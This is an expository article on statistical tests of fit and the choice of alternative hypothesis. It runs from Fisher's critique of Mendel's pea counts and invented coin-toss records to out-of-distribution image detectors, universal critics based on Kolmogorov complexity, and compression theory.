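Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, published in 1866, produced a famous example of data that fit a theory too well. Mendel's theory predicts that when hybrids fertilise themselves, a quarter of the offspring will show the recessive trait, such as green seeds instead of yellow. In seven experiments he counted 19,959 seeds and plants, of which 5,010, or 25.1%, were recessive.

In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), Fisher measured how well all of Mendel's experiments fit the theory. He used the chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared deviation from the expected count by its variance and adds up the results. If the theory is right and the counts are honest, each independent comparison adds 1 on average. The total was 2.14 for the seven experiments, where chance would give about 7, and 41.6 for all of Mendel's data, where chance would give about 84.

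Using an approximation, Fisher put the probability of such a close fit arising by chance at 7 in 100,000. An exact calculation gives about 3 in 100,000. He concluded that someone had falsified the results of most of the experiments, and suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have deceived him.

The usual test of fit rejects a theory when the total is too large. Fisher also considered very small totals, which are just as improbable. He had written in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* that an extremely good fit disproves a hypothesis as definitely as an extremely bad one. But the hypothesis here has two parts, that Mendel's ratios are right and that the counts are independent and honestly recorded, and we can't tell from one improbable total which part failed. It would be absurd to conclude from such a close match that Mendel's ratios are wrong, and we avoid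 this mistake only by considering what else could have produced the counts.

Suppose first that the alternative is a different theory of inheritance, in which 26% of the offspring are recessive. The seven experiments then give a likelihood ratio of 0.016, or about 64 to 1 in favour of Mendel's theory, so their close fit is strong evidence for it.

Suppose the theory is right but someone adjusted the counts, or left out bad ones, so that the deviations have only half the variance that chance would give. If we treat the deviations as normal, the likelihood ratio is 2^(n/2) × e^(−t/2), where n is the number of comparisons and t is the chi-squared total.

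| Rival to honest counts with Mendel's ratios | Data | Q/P |
|---|---|---|
| 26% recessive, honestly counted | Seven experiments | 0.016 |
| Mendel's ratios, half the variance | Seven experiments | 3.9 |
| Mendel's ratios, half the variance | All 84 comparisons | About 4,000 |

The seven experiments therefore support the theory but count slightly against the records. As in the 1933 variance example, the alternative has the smaller spread, so the best test rejects points near the centre.

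The ratio of 4,000 overstates the evidence for tampering, because we assumed that adjustment removes half the variance after seeing that the data show almost exactly that. If adjustment removes only a quarter of the variance, the ratio is about 170. If it removes three quarters, the ratio is 0.015, and the data favour honest counting by about 66 to 1. To calculate the ratio, we therefore have to specify how much variance tampering removes.

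Some of Mendel's defenders question P instead. Pea pollen forms in groups of four, with two grains of each type, so the numbers of the two types might vary less than in independent draws, which would make close fits unsurprising. But a flower makes far more pollen than its few seeds need, so the types of the grains that fertilise them are close to independent. The effect is therefore unlikely to halve the variance.

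A more promising reply is that Mendel repeated experiments that disappointed him. He reports doing so once, when he expected a ratio of 2 to 1 in 100 plants, got 60 to 40, and tried again and got 65 to 35. In *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2010), Ana Pires and João Branco assume that Mendel repeated an experiment when its fit was among roughly the worst fifth that chance would produce, and then reported only the better result. This is enough to account for the overall closeness of his results to the expected ratios, without any invented counts.

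Fisher's other main piece of evidence was a set of counts that matched the wrong expectation. To find out which plants with the dominant trait were hybrids, Mendel grew ten offspring from each and looked for the recessive trait. Two thirds of the plants should be hybrids. But all ten offspring of a hybrid show the dominant trait with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, and Mendel would then have classed the plant as purebred. Among 600 plants, he should therefore have counted about 222 as purebred rather than 200, but he counted 201. Fisher calculated that a count that low would occur by chance about once in 29 trials.

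The likelihood ratio of a true proportion of one third to Fisher's corrected proportion is 5.3. But a proportion of one third could arise without tampering. Daniel Hartl and Daniel Fairbanks suggested in *Mud Sticks* (2007) that Mendel grew more than ten offspring from at least some plants. With 15 from each, the expected count is 205. A count of 201 is only about 1.4 times as probable if an assistant steered the count towards 200, with half the usual variance, as it is if Mendel grew enough offspring to classify nearly every plant correctly.

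## How does the choice of alternative change the verdict?

Mendel's counts supported his theory against one alternative, but comparing them with another gave slight evidence against his records. The record of 20 tosses that starts HTHH shows the same effect more clearly because we can specify each alternative exactly. The record has ten heads, ten tails, 15 switches and four repeats, and a fair coin produces it with probability 0.5²⁰.

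| Rival (Q) | Probability of the record under Q | Q/P |
|---|---|---|
| A person who switches 70% of the time | 0.5 × 0.7¹⁵ × 0.3⁴ | 20.2 |
| A coin that lands heads 70% of the time | 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3¹⁰ | 0.17 |
| A process that switches 30% of the time | 0.5 × 0.3¹⁵ × 0.7⁴ | 0.002 |
| A process that always gives exactly this record | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| An equal mixture of the first three | The average of their probabilities | 6.8 |

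With the same cutoff ratio of 18, the teacher rejects the record if the alternative is the person who switches 70% of the time. If the alternative is the biased coin, the record favours the fair coin by about 6 to 1. If it is the process that switches 30% of the time, the record favours the fair coin by about 550 to 1. If it is the mixture, the ratio of 6.8 is evidence that the record was invented, but not enough to reject it.

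Which feature of the record counts as evidence depends on the alternative. For the biased coin, only the number of heads matters, and every record with ten heads has a ratio of 0.17, however often it switches between heads and tails. For the two switching processes, only the number of switches matters, but a high number favours one of them and counts against the other. None of these verdicts is wrong, because a teacher who suspects a biased coin is asking a different question from one who suspects that a student invented the tosses.

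### A rival that predicts the record exactly

The fourth rival gives by far the highest ratio, but we could only have written it down after seeing the record. If we instead list all 1,048,576 exact rivals in advance and weight them equally, their mixture gives every record the same probability as the fair coin does, so the ratio is 1.

The same kind of alternative is legitimate if we name it in advance. Suppose a textbook prints ten sample records and the teacher suspects that some students copy one. A student who copies one at random writes each of the ten with probability 1/10, so a record that matches one of them has a likelihood ratio of about 105,000. Even if only one student in a thousand copies, the posterior odds that the student copied are about 105 to 1. A record that matches none of the ten has a ratio of 0.

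Choosing a switching rate after counting the switches is a milder version of the same mistake. Picking the rate that makes this record most probable, 15/19 or about 79%, raises the ratio from 20.2 to 29.7.

### When there are several possible rivals

There are four common ways to choose Q when we have more than one rival in mind. The table shows each one applied to the same record.

| Choice of Q | Score | Example | Score of the record |
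|---|---|---|---|
| One named rival | Q(x)/P(x) | Switches 70% of the time | 20.2 |
| Weighted mixture | (w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …)/P(x) | Equal weights on the first three rivals | 6.8 |
| Best-fitting rival | Largest Q(x)/P(x) in a family | Any constant switching rate | 29.7 |
| Least favourable rival | Q(x)/P(x) for the mixture that is hardest to detect | Switches either 70% or 30% of the time | 10.1 |

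The lemma guarantees the greatest power against the one named alternative, but not against others. The test that rejects records with 15 or more switches rejects about one in 104 from a fair coin, but only about one in 67,000 from a process that switches 30% of the time.

We can combine the rivals into a weighted mixture, a single Q that averages their probabilities using weights that add up to 1. The resulting ratio is the weighted average of the separate ratios. Theis recommends this approach when a sample can fail to be realistic in several ways. For example, one rival to a genuine photograph might be an image with the blocky artefacts of heavy JPEG compression.

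The mixture is a proper distribution, so the lemma applies to it, and the test has the greatest possible power averaged over the rivals with those weights. The mixture's ratio is never less than a rival's own ratio multiplied by that rival's weight, so with three equal weights we lose at most a factor of three, or 1.6 bits. That loss matters for 20 tosses, but it is small for 201 tosses from a person who switches 70% of the time, which provide about 24 bits of evidence on average.

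The weights are hard to choose. If we put 90% of the weight on the process that switches 30% of the time and 5% on each of the other two alternatives, the ratio for our record falls from 6.8 to 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way.

In 1933, Neyman and Pearson accepted that we might prefer a test that does well against the more probable alternatives. When exact prior probabilities exist, as in some problems of Mendelian inheritance, they saw that we could in theory use them to weight the alternatives and find the test with the lowest average miss rate. But in general they doubted the value of combining the probability of the data under a hypothesis with the prior probability of that hypothesis. They thought that vague reasons for trusting one alternative more than another belonged in the investigator's final judgement and not in the test.

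Their doubt is strongest when the weights are supposed to be the probabilities that each rival is true. We can also use weights to express which failures we most want to catch. The test's guarantee is then still valid, but it applies to an average that we chose.

Comparing P with its best-fitting rival gives what statisticians call the generalised likelihood ratio. It is essentially the formula Pearson devised after Gosset's letter, with a whole family of rivals and no weights. Neyman and Pearson showed how it works for a sample from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation might both differ from those under P. If we plot the sample's mean against its standard deviation, the best test against each rival rejects samples inside or outside a circle, and the circle moves as the rival changes. The generalised test accepts samples in a region around P's mean and standard deviation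 that most of the separate tests would also accept.

They called the result "essentially one of compromise" and did not claim that it was the best test. The test adapts to the data without any weights, but its score overstates the evidence. For each record, we use the switching rate that fits it best, so these probabilities add up to about 6.15 over all records instead of 1. The score therefore averages about 6.15 for a fair coin, so it isn't an e-value. Dividing by 6.15 corrects this and lowers the record's score from 29.7 to 4.8.

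The overstatement grows as the family gets larger. If the family includes every possible distribution, its best-fitting member always gives x probability 1, so the score is 1/P(x). The test then rejects the samples with the lowest probability under P, which is the rule that failed for coins. A generalised ratio is therefore useful only when we restrict the family and calculate how often P produces a score at least as high. Here a fair coin gives 15 or more switches, or four or fewer, 1.9% of the time.

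**Least favourable rival.** We can instead choose the test with the highest power against its worst rival, which is called a minimax test. To find it, we choose the weights that make the mixture hardest to distinguish from P, and build the most powerful test against that mixture. If this test's power against every rival is at least its average power under those weights, no other test of the same size has higher worst-case power. Any other test's worst-case power can't exceed its own average, which by the lemma can't exceed our test's average.

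Suppose the alternatives are a person who switches 70% of the time and a process that switches 30% of the time. By symmetry, the hardest mixture to detect weights them equally. The table compares tests that all have a size of 1.9%.

| Test | Power against 70% switching | Power against 30% switching |
|---|---|---|
| Best against 70% switching alone | 37% | About 0% |
| Mixture with weights of 90% and 10% | 36% | 5% |
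| Mixture with equal weights | 28% | 28% |

Protecting against both rivals therefore lowers power against the first by 9 percentage points. A weakness of the minimax approach is that the hardest rival to detect may be one that nobody cares about. If we include every switching rate above 50%, the hardest to detect is almost a fair coin, and no test rejects it much more often than it rejects genuine records. We therefore have to decide which small departures to ignore. If we ignore rates below 60%, the test that rejects at 15 or more switches detects at least 7% of invented records.

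### Images from somewhere else

With coins we could at least list some alternatives. The operator of a photo classifier usually can't say what kinds of foreign images will arrive, so the true Q is unknown. Zhang and Wischik point out that many published detectors still have the form of a likelihood ratio, with a substitute for Q. They call this substitute a proxy, and we will call it a stand-in alternative.

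The detectors' scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Testing a sample by its density alone amounts to a likelihood ratio test against a flat alternative. Bishop pointed out this assumption in 1994, and it is still in use. Lin and Gu argue that most detectors that measure the distance between a sample's features and the training data also implicitly rely on a flat alternative. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, justify using density by the same assumption. They trained a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. This changes the alternative, because a distribution that is flat over features generally isn't flat over pixels.

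A large collection of other images is a more informative stand-in for the alternative. In 2018 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing any overlap with the test images. They used the collection to continue training their model of the genuine images, rather than to calculate a ratio. The training added a penalty whenever the log density of a genuine image did not exceed that of an auxiliary image by a fixed margin, equal to the number of pixels. In 2020 Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one model on genuine images and another on general images, and used the ratio of their densities.

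The ratio helps because both models give smooth, simple pictures a high density, so the effect of smoothness largely cancels. What remains is whatever distinguishes the training photographs from images in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that real auxiliary images worked better than altered copies of the training images. Zhang and Wischik suspect that the auxiliary images resemble the foreign images used in the tests, or come from many of the same sources. If so, the method's success depends partly on how well someone anticipated those foreign images.

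By 2025 researchers were building such stand-ins for particular uses. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* deals with street scenes, where a self-driving car must notice objects that its vision system never learned. Its method pastes cutouts of unfamiliar objects at random places in ordinary street scenes and trains a classifier to separate the pasted pixels from the rest. The classifier's output gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio.

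The researchers treat the pasted objects as a biased sample of what might appear on a road. An ordinary classifier became overconfident about pixels unlike any in its training data, so they trained theirs to output a range of possible ratios. Across five benchmarks, the method averaged a false positive rate of 2.5%, the lowest among the leading methods. Its average precision, which measures how many of the flagged pixels belong to unknown objects across all thresholds, was 90.91%.

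### Copies with the content spoiled

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the training data to build a stand-in for the unknown alternative. They started with bacterial DNA, where a classifier trained on known bacteria will encounter unidentified species. Their model gave a high likelihood to many sequences from bacteria outside the training set, largely because of the sequences' share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria but does little to identify the species.

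Images may have a similar problem. In FashionMNIST's pictures of clothes, most pixels are black background, and the share of black pixels correlated at 0.85 with the model's log-likelihood. Images of handwritten digits have even more black pixels, so the model gives them a high likelihood.

Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the genuine images. This is P.
2. Copy the images and replace a random 10% to 20% of the pixels with other values, which spoils the shapes but leaves the general statistics of the background.
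3. Train a second model of the same design on the spoiled copies. This is Q.
4. Score each new image by Q(x)/P(x).

The method assumes that an image consists of independent background and content, and that both models describe the background equally well. The background's contribution then cancels in the ratio Q/P. If both models give a black corner pixel a probability of 0.98, the ratio for that pixel is 1, so it contributes nothing to the score. If P gives a pixel on the edge of a shirt a probability of 0.3 and Q gives it 0.1, the ratio is 1/3, which is evidence that the image is genuine.

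| Genuine data | Foreign data | Density alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST clothes | MNIST digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

These are large gains, but the ratio doesn't work here in the way the lemma suggests. For the digits, its logarithm clusters around zero, so the model of spoiled clothes fits a digit about as well as the model of clothes does, and neither is a good account of where the digit came from. The detector works because genuine clothes score much lower, since P fits them far better than Q does. If we used the ratio as evidence and rejected an image only at 18 or more, we would catch hardly any digits, so we have to set the threshold from the scores of genuine images.

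The lemma guarantees nothing about samples that come from neither P nor Q, and an estimate of the ratio can fail on them. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate genuine images of clothes from spoiled copies, which is another way to estimate such a ratio. It scored 0.455 on the digits, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that features good for spotting spoiled copies may not help with other foreign images.

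### The length of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the reversal to the simplicity of the out-of-distribution images. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, the likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at each step. Across 12 image datasets, images with smaller compressed files tended to have higher log-likelihoods under models trained on CIFAR-10, with a correlation below −0.9.

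They therefore used a standard image compressor, such as PNG, as the stand-in. If the compressor needs L(x) bits to store the image x, they set Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), so an image that compresses to one bit less is twice as probable. The base-2 logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is then

−log₂ P(x) − L(x),

which is the number of bits that the compressor saves compared with a code based on P.

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 0.589 bits per value for images of a single colour. If the compressor needs only 0.1 bits per value, it saves 0.489 bits on each of the 3,072 values, or about 1,500 bits in all, which is overwhelming evidence for the compressor's distribution over the model's. For a photograph, the trained model should need fewer bits than the compressor, so the score should be negative.

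This stand-in needs no out-of-distribution images, second model or tuning. The table gives the scores for two kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Images compared with the training set | Glow, density alone | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, density alone | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single flat colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
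| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The ratio fixes the failures on simple images but helps much less on CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but of different objects. On TinyImageNet, the ratio makes PixelCNN++ worse. The last row should be 0.5, because those photographs are genuine. Glow's 0.618 means that it rates new genuine photographs as somewhat less realistic than its training images, probably because it fits the training images too closely. All the comparisons use training images as the genuine ones, so this overfitting probably also explains part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100.

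### Texture and labels

Mingtian Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a model of local texture as the stand-in for the alternative. They trained two models on the same genuine images, one that uses the whole image and one that uses only a small patch around each pixel. The two models gave foreign images similar likelihoods, which suggests that edges and smooth areas look much the same in most collections. Dividing the local model's probability by the full model's should therefore cancel the texture and leave the large-scale arrangement. In our notation the local model is Q, although it was trained only on genuine images.

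A classifier's uncertainty about the label can also serve as a score. The classifier gives each image a probability for every class, such as cat or truck, and the detector flags the image if these probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over many classes. Zhang and Wischik show that this amounts to a likelihood ratio test whose alternative Q(x) is proportional to exp(H(x)) × P(x), where H(x) is the entropy. They know of no work on what samples from such a Q would look like.

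With ten classes, e^H is 1 when the classifier is certain and 10 when it considers all classes equally likely. This Q therefore produces only images that P can also produce, and favours the ambiguous ones by a factor of at most ten. It describes a collection of house numbers poorly, and better fits an operator who wants to find genuine images that are hard to classify.

The results fit this reading. At telling digits from clothes, Ren and colleagues measured 0.746 for label entropy and 0.994 for their ratio. Li and colleagues explain that label entropy fails because some genuine images are ambiguous and a classifier can be confident about foreign ones. Writing label entropy as a likelihood ratio doesn't fix these faults, because we can write any test that way by constructing a suitable alternative.

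### Does the stand-in define the difference?

Researchers often say they want to detect images that differ in meaning, or semantics, and not just in pixels. Zhang and Wischik reply that semantics is hard to define rigorously, and they propose defining the semantics of P as the features that are absent from the stand-in Q. On this view, a house number differs in meaning from CIFAR-10 only relative to a particular stand-in, and may not differ relative to another.

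The definition gives odd results for some stand-ins. If Q consists of the CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white, P has only colour that Q lacks, so the "meaning" of a cat photograph would be its colours. Researchers do something similar. Ren and colleagues define an image as foreign if its class is not among the training classes. Yet to detect house numbers, they chose their stand-in's settings, such as how many pixels to corrupt, by checking how well it picked out grey versions of CIFAR-10 images. Those images keep their original classes, so they aren't foreign by that definition.

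Benchmarks can test the claim because each one supplies a particular foreign collection. Paplhám and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark is a plain classification problem, so the best possible score is the likelihood ratio with the benchmark's foreign collection as Q. A stand-in for that ratio does well if it ranks images in much the same way, and tuning it on the test collection gives the detector advance information about Q.

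Li and colleagues showed how little such tuning can carry over from one alternative to another. Using four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they measured how far the internal features of new images were from those of the training images. They then kept only the directions in feature space that best separated one outside collection from the training images, which raised the area under the ROC curve by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the classifiers, the directions that best revealed unfamiliar objects made the detector significantly worse at detecting pictures of textures and a collection of plants and animals. Which differences were informative depended on the researchers' choice of Q.

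The compressed-file results support the same conclusion. A general compressor has no information about objects, so when it stands in for the alternative, the test barely distinguishes CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share no labels.

Other evidence suggests that the choice matters less in practice than this implies. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods of estimating uncertainty by how well they detected foreign images, once with CIFAR-100 as the foreign collection and once with collections much less like CIFAR-10. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, so methods that did well in one test tended to do well in the other. On a collection of photographs of faces, the correlation was 0.74. However, similar rankings don't mean similar scores, and the methods in this comparison did not choose their own stand-ins.

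Zhang and Wischik are right that a score measures a difference from the chosen Q, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one Q to another. But users usually have some idea of what they need to detect before they choose a stand-in. For example, the researchers call the pasted objects in the street scenes approximations and worry about their bias, which makes sense only if there is a real distribution of obstacles that the stand-in can match well or badly. If the stand-in defined what counts as an unknown object, a detector that found every pasted object but missed a real mattress on the road would have made no mistake.

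No choice of alternative for images had become standard by 2026. Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier on auxiliary images doesn't solve the basic problem, and that density models also have serious limits. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests whole batches of images by comparing the responses of many parts of a model instead of a single ratio. Bomatter and colleagues test the noise that each image turns into, which requires no foreign data. They report strict control of the false positive rate and no bias towards simple images, but a foreign image that turned into ordinary-looking noise would still pass.

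## Can one alternative cover every way of being unrealistic?

One test can cover several rivals if its alternative is a mixture of them, but it gives slightly less evidence against each than a test built for that rival alone. Theis extends the mixture to every distribution that a computer program could describe and calls the resulting score a universal critic.

The mixture sets a weight for each rival before anyone sees the sample. This avoids the earlier mistake of comparing P with whichever distribution best fits the sample, since that distribution always gives the sample a probability of 1.

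### Building the mixture

1. List the rivals. A distribution is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any sample as accurately as we like. Programs are finite strings of bits, so we can number them, and the distributions they describe become Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on.
2. Give each rival a weight, with larger weights for rivals that are simpler to describe. A common choice is 2 to the power of minus the number of bits in the description.
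3. Add up the weighted probabilities to get S(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …
4. Use S as the alternative, and score the sample by log₂ S(x) − log₂ P(x).

A toy language with only four descriptions shows how this works. P is again the fair coin, and we score two records of 20 tosses.

| Description | Distribution | Weight | Q/P for the record that starts HTHH | Q/P for HTHT…HT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fair coin | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
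| 10 | Switches 70% of the time | 1/4 | 20.2 | 598 |
| 110 | Switches 30% of the time | 1/8 | 0.002 | 0.00006 |
| 111 | Always writes HTHT…HT | 1/8 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| | Mixture S | | 5.5 | About 131,000 |

The scores, 2.5 bits and 17 bits, are the base-2 logarithms of the last row. The weights add up to 1 here, and they could not add up to more because no description is the beginning of another.

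A real programming language has infinitely many descriptions, which causes a problem in the first step. Some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no method can identify all of them in advance, so nobody can list exactly the computable distributions. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual solution. Ray Solomonoff proposed mixtures of this kind in the 1960s to predict any sequence, and Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous by widening the list to include every function whose values add up to at most 1 and can be approached from below by a program. A program that never answers then contributes zero. As a result, S adds up to less than 1, but this only makes the test slightly more cautious.

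Theis shows that if we treat the weights as prior probabilities, the posterior probability of P is P's weight divided by S(x)/P(x). In the toy language, this is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, for the record that starts HTHH. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, S(x)/P(x) cannot fall below P's weight. The fair coin has a weight of 1/2, so no record can score below −1 bit.

### The shortest program

The same score can also be written without a mixture, using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million heads in a row has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, describes K(x) as the best achievable compressed size of x.

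A code based on P needs about −log₂ P(x) bits to store x. The difference between this and the length of the shortest program,

−log₂ P(x) − K(x),

is the randomness deficiency of x. It has the same form as the earlier score based on compressed file size, with the best possible program in place of PNG. A large deficiency means that x has a pattern that P does not account for.

Randomness deficiency agrees with the universal critic because −log₂ S(x) and K(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x, a result called the coding theorem. The mixture includes a rival that always produces x, and its weight is about 2^(−K(x)), so S(x) is at least about that large. Conversely, we can turn S into a code that stores x in about −log₂ S(x) bits. A program that contains the decoder can print x from those bits, so K(x) cannot be much larger than −log₂ S(x).

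We can show by counting that a fair coin rarely produces a record with a high deficiency. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c records of n tosses has a complexity below n − c, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. All records are equally likely, so a deficiency above 10 bits occurs less than once in 1,024 records.

The same guarantee holds for any P, because S(x)/P(x) averages at most 1 over samples from P and is therefore an e-value. E-values came from this theory, and *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (Potapov and Kalnishkan, 2026) traces them to Levin's tests of randomness.

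### Every computable rival at a fixed price

The main result takes two lines to derive. S(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × Q(x), where w is the weight of some rival Q. So S(x) is at least w × Q(x). Dividing by P(x) and taking logarithms gives

log₂ (S(x)/P(x)) ≥ log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)) − log₂ (1/w).

The universal critic's score is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits below the score against Q, and log₂(1/w) is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe Q. This limit is the same for every sample, whatever its length. In the toy language, log₂(1/w) is 2 bits for the inventor who switches 70% of the time, and the record that starts HTHH scores 4.33 bits against that inventor. The universal critic's score for the record must then be at least 2.33 bits, and it is 2.47.

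The result also covers tests that weren't designed to compare P with an alternative. Hamdi and colleagues define a critic as any score for which 2^score averages at most 1 over samples from P. Multiplying 2^score by P(x) gives probabilities Q(x) that add up to at most 1, so every critic is the log ratio of some such Q to P. The universal critic matches every critic that a program can approximate from below, up to a constant that depends on the critic.

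One of their examples tests the longest run of heads, which in n fair tosses is usually close to log₂ n. The critic's score is the logarithm of one plus the gap between the two, minus a small correction. Suppose someone writes 65,536 tosses like a fair coin, except that they always switch after four identical results. The longest run would be about 16 in a genuine record, but here it is 4. The correction is about 1.8 bits, so the score is log₂ 13 − 1.8, or about 1.9 bits. That is a likelihood ratio of only about 3.7, even though a fair coin would almost never produce such a record.

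The universal critic does far better because a computable rival can reproduce this person's habit. After four identical results, the rival gives the opposite result a probability of 1 instead of ½, which adds one bit to the log ratio. This happens about once in 15 tosses, so the whole record adds about 4,400 bits. If the habit takes 100 bits to describe, the universal critic's score is still at least about 4,300 bits.

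### Averages and batches

If the samples come from Q, the average score has upper and lower bounds given by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average score of a test against Q alone.

The average score is at most the divergence, because no distribution gives Q's samples a higher average log-probability than Q does. By the inequality above, it is also at least the divergence minus log₂(1/w). When Q is P itself, the divergence is zero, so genuine samples score zero or less on average.

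For the inventor who switches 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.119 bits per pair of neighbouring tosses, or 2.3 bits for 20 tosses. Giving the inventor a weight of 1/1,024 subtracts 10 bits, so the lower limit for one 20-toss record is −7.7 bits, which guarantees nothing. For a single record of 201 tosses, the lower and upper limits are 13.7 and 23.7 bits, so the critic will usually detect the inventor.

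Several samples from the same source help in the same way. Theis defines a batch score in which each rival has to explain all the samples:

log₂ Σ wₙ Qₙ(x₁) × … × Qₙ(x_B) − log₂ (P(x₁) × … × P(x_B)).

We subtract the log₂(1/w) bits for describing a rival only once per batch of B samples, so the average score per sample is at least the divergence minus log₂(1/w)/B. With ten records from the same inventor, this deduction falls from 10 bits to 1 bit per record, and the lower bound rises to 1.3 bits per record.

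The batch score equals the total from scoring the samples one at a time and updating the weights after each. Suppose the mixture contains only the fair coin and the inventor, with a weight of 1/1,024 on the inventor, and every record has 15 switches.

| Records seen | Weight of the inventor afterwards | Batch score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 89% | 3.17 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 7.34 |

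The first record adds almost nothing to the score, but the fourth adds 4.2 bits, nearly the 4.33 bits that a test designed for this inventor would add.

As B grows, the average score per sample approaches the divergence, so the same formula can score a single picture or compare whole distributions.

### A flat image, a repeated image and an exact record

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed only about 1,800 bits for an image of a single colour, far fewer than for a photograph. But if a 200-bit program can print that image, the universal critic's score is at least 1,600 bits, which is overwhelming evidence against the model as the source. If one photograph in a thousand were pure black, an accurate P would need only about 10 bits for it, and the score would not be high.

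Static also gets a high score, although it is hard to compress. A program that prints one particular image of static can't be much shorter than a list of its pixels, which takes 24,576 bits at 8 bits per value. But a model of photographs would usually need even more bits to encode the image, and the alternative "every pixel is random" has a very short description. A simple alternative can therefore produce samples that are individually complex.

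A generator that has memorised 50,000 training photographs and returns one at random is much harder to catch. A description of this generator would have to include every photograph. At about 10,600 bits each, the figure for new CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow, that comes to about 530 million bits. The evidence from one output can't offset that length, and each output is a genuine photograph anyway. Theis accepts this result, since a person who saw only one of these pictures couldn't tell that it was memorised either.

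A batch is different, because the generator will eventually repeat a photograph. With 50,000 to choose from, a batch of about 263 has an even chance of containing a repeat. If programs can use P, they can store a new photograph in about 10,600 bits. The rival "choose at random from these 262 photographs" stores the repeated photograph only once, which saves about 10,600 bits, while choosing at random 263 times takes only about 2,100. The critic would therefore flag a batch with a repeat long before all 50,000 photographs had appeared.

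The remaining case is the alternative that always produces exactly the record we observed. On any 20 tosses it scores 20 bits against the fair coin, before subtracting a penalty of about K(x). Most records have no description much shorter than the record itself, so the penalty cancels the 20 bits and leaves a score near zero or below. For the alternating record, the penalty is small and hardly grows with length. If the shortest program that prints the record takes 12 bits, 20 alternating tosses score at least 8 bits and 100 score at least 88.

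This makes Royall's reply about the ace of diamonds more exact. We may look for the best-fitting rival after seeing the sample, provided we subtract the penalty that the mixture assigned to it beforehand.

### Compression without shared randomness

The generator with a fixed stock of pictures resembles a decoder in image compression. If each compressed file has R bits, there are only 2^R possible files, so a decoder without randomness can produce at most 2^R pictures.

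Earlier theory treated this as a serious problem. It required the decoder's output to have the same distribution as real images. To do this at the smallest file size, the encoder and decoder had to share many random bits, so that the same file could produce different pictures at different times. Yet engineers had never found that their systems needed these bits.

Hamdi and colleagues explain the gap by changing the requirement. They model an image as a sequence of n independent symbols and use a critic to score a batch of outputs. For every critic whose scores a program can approximate from below, the average score must stay bounded as n grows. Under this requirement, shared randomness does not improve the trade-off between file size and accuracy, as long as the batch grows more slowly than exponentially with n.

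The proof uses a fixed list of pictures drawn at random from P, one for each possible file. The encoder sends the index of a picture on the list that resembles the original. Because every picture on the list was drawn from P, a critic has no evidence against them until the same picture appears twice.

With files of R bits and a batch of B pictures, the chance of a repeat is at most about B²/2^R. For 100-bit files and a batch of a million pictures, that is less than one in a billion billion. For 30-bit files and a batch of 10,000, the limit rises to about 9%.

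If the batch grows faster than the number of possible outputs, the new requirement is equivalent to matching the whole distribution, as in the old theory, and shared randomness helps again. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of possible outputs has about 7,400 digits, so no real observer could examine a batch that large. Shared randomness is also necessary for batches that grow exponentially at a high enough rate, but exactly when it starts to help is an open question.

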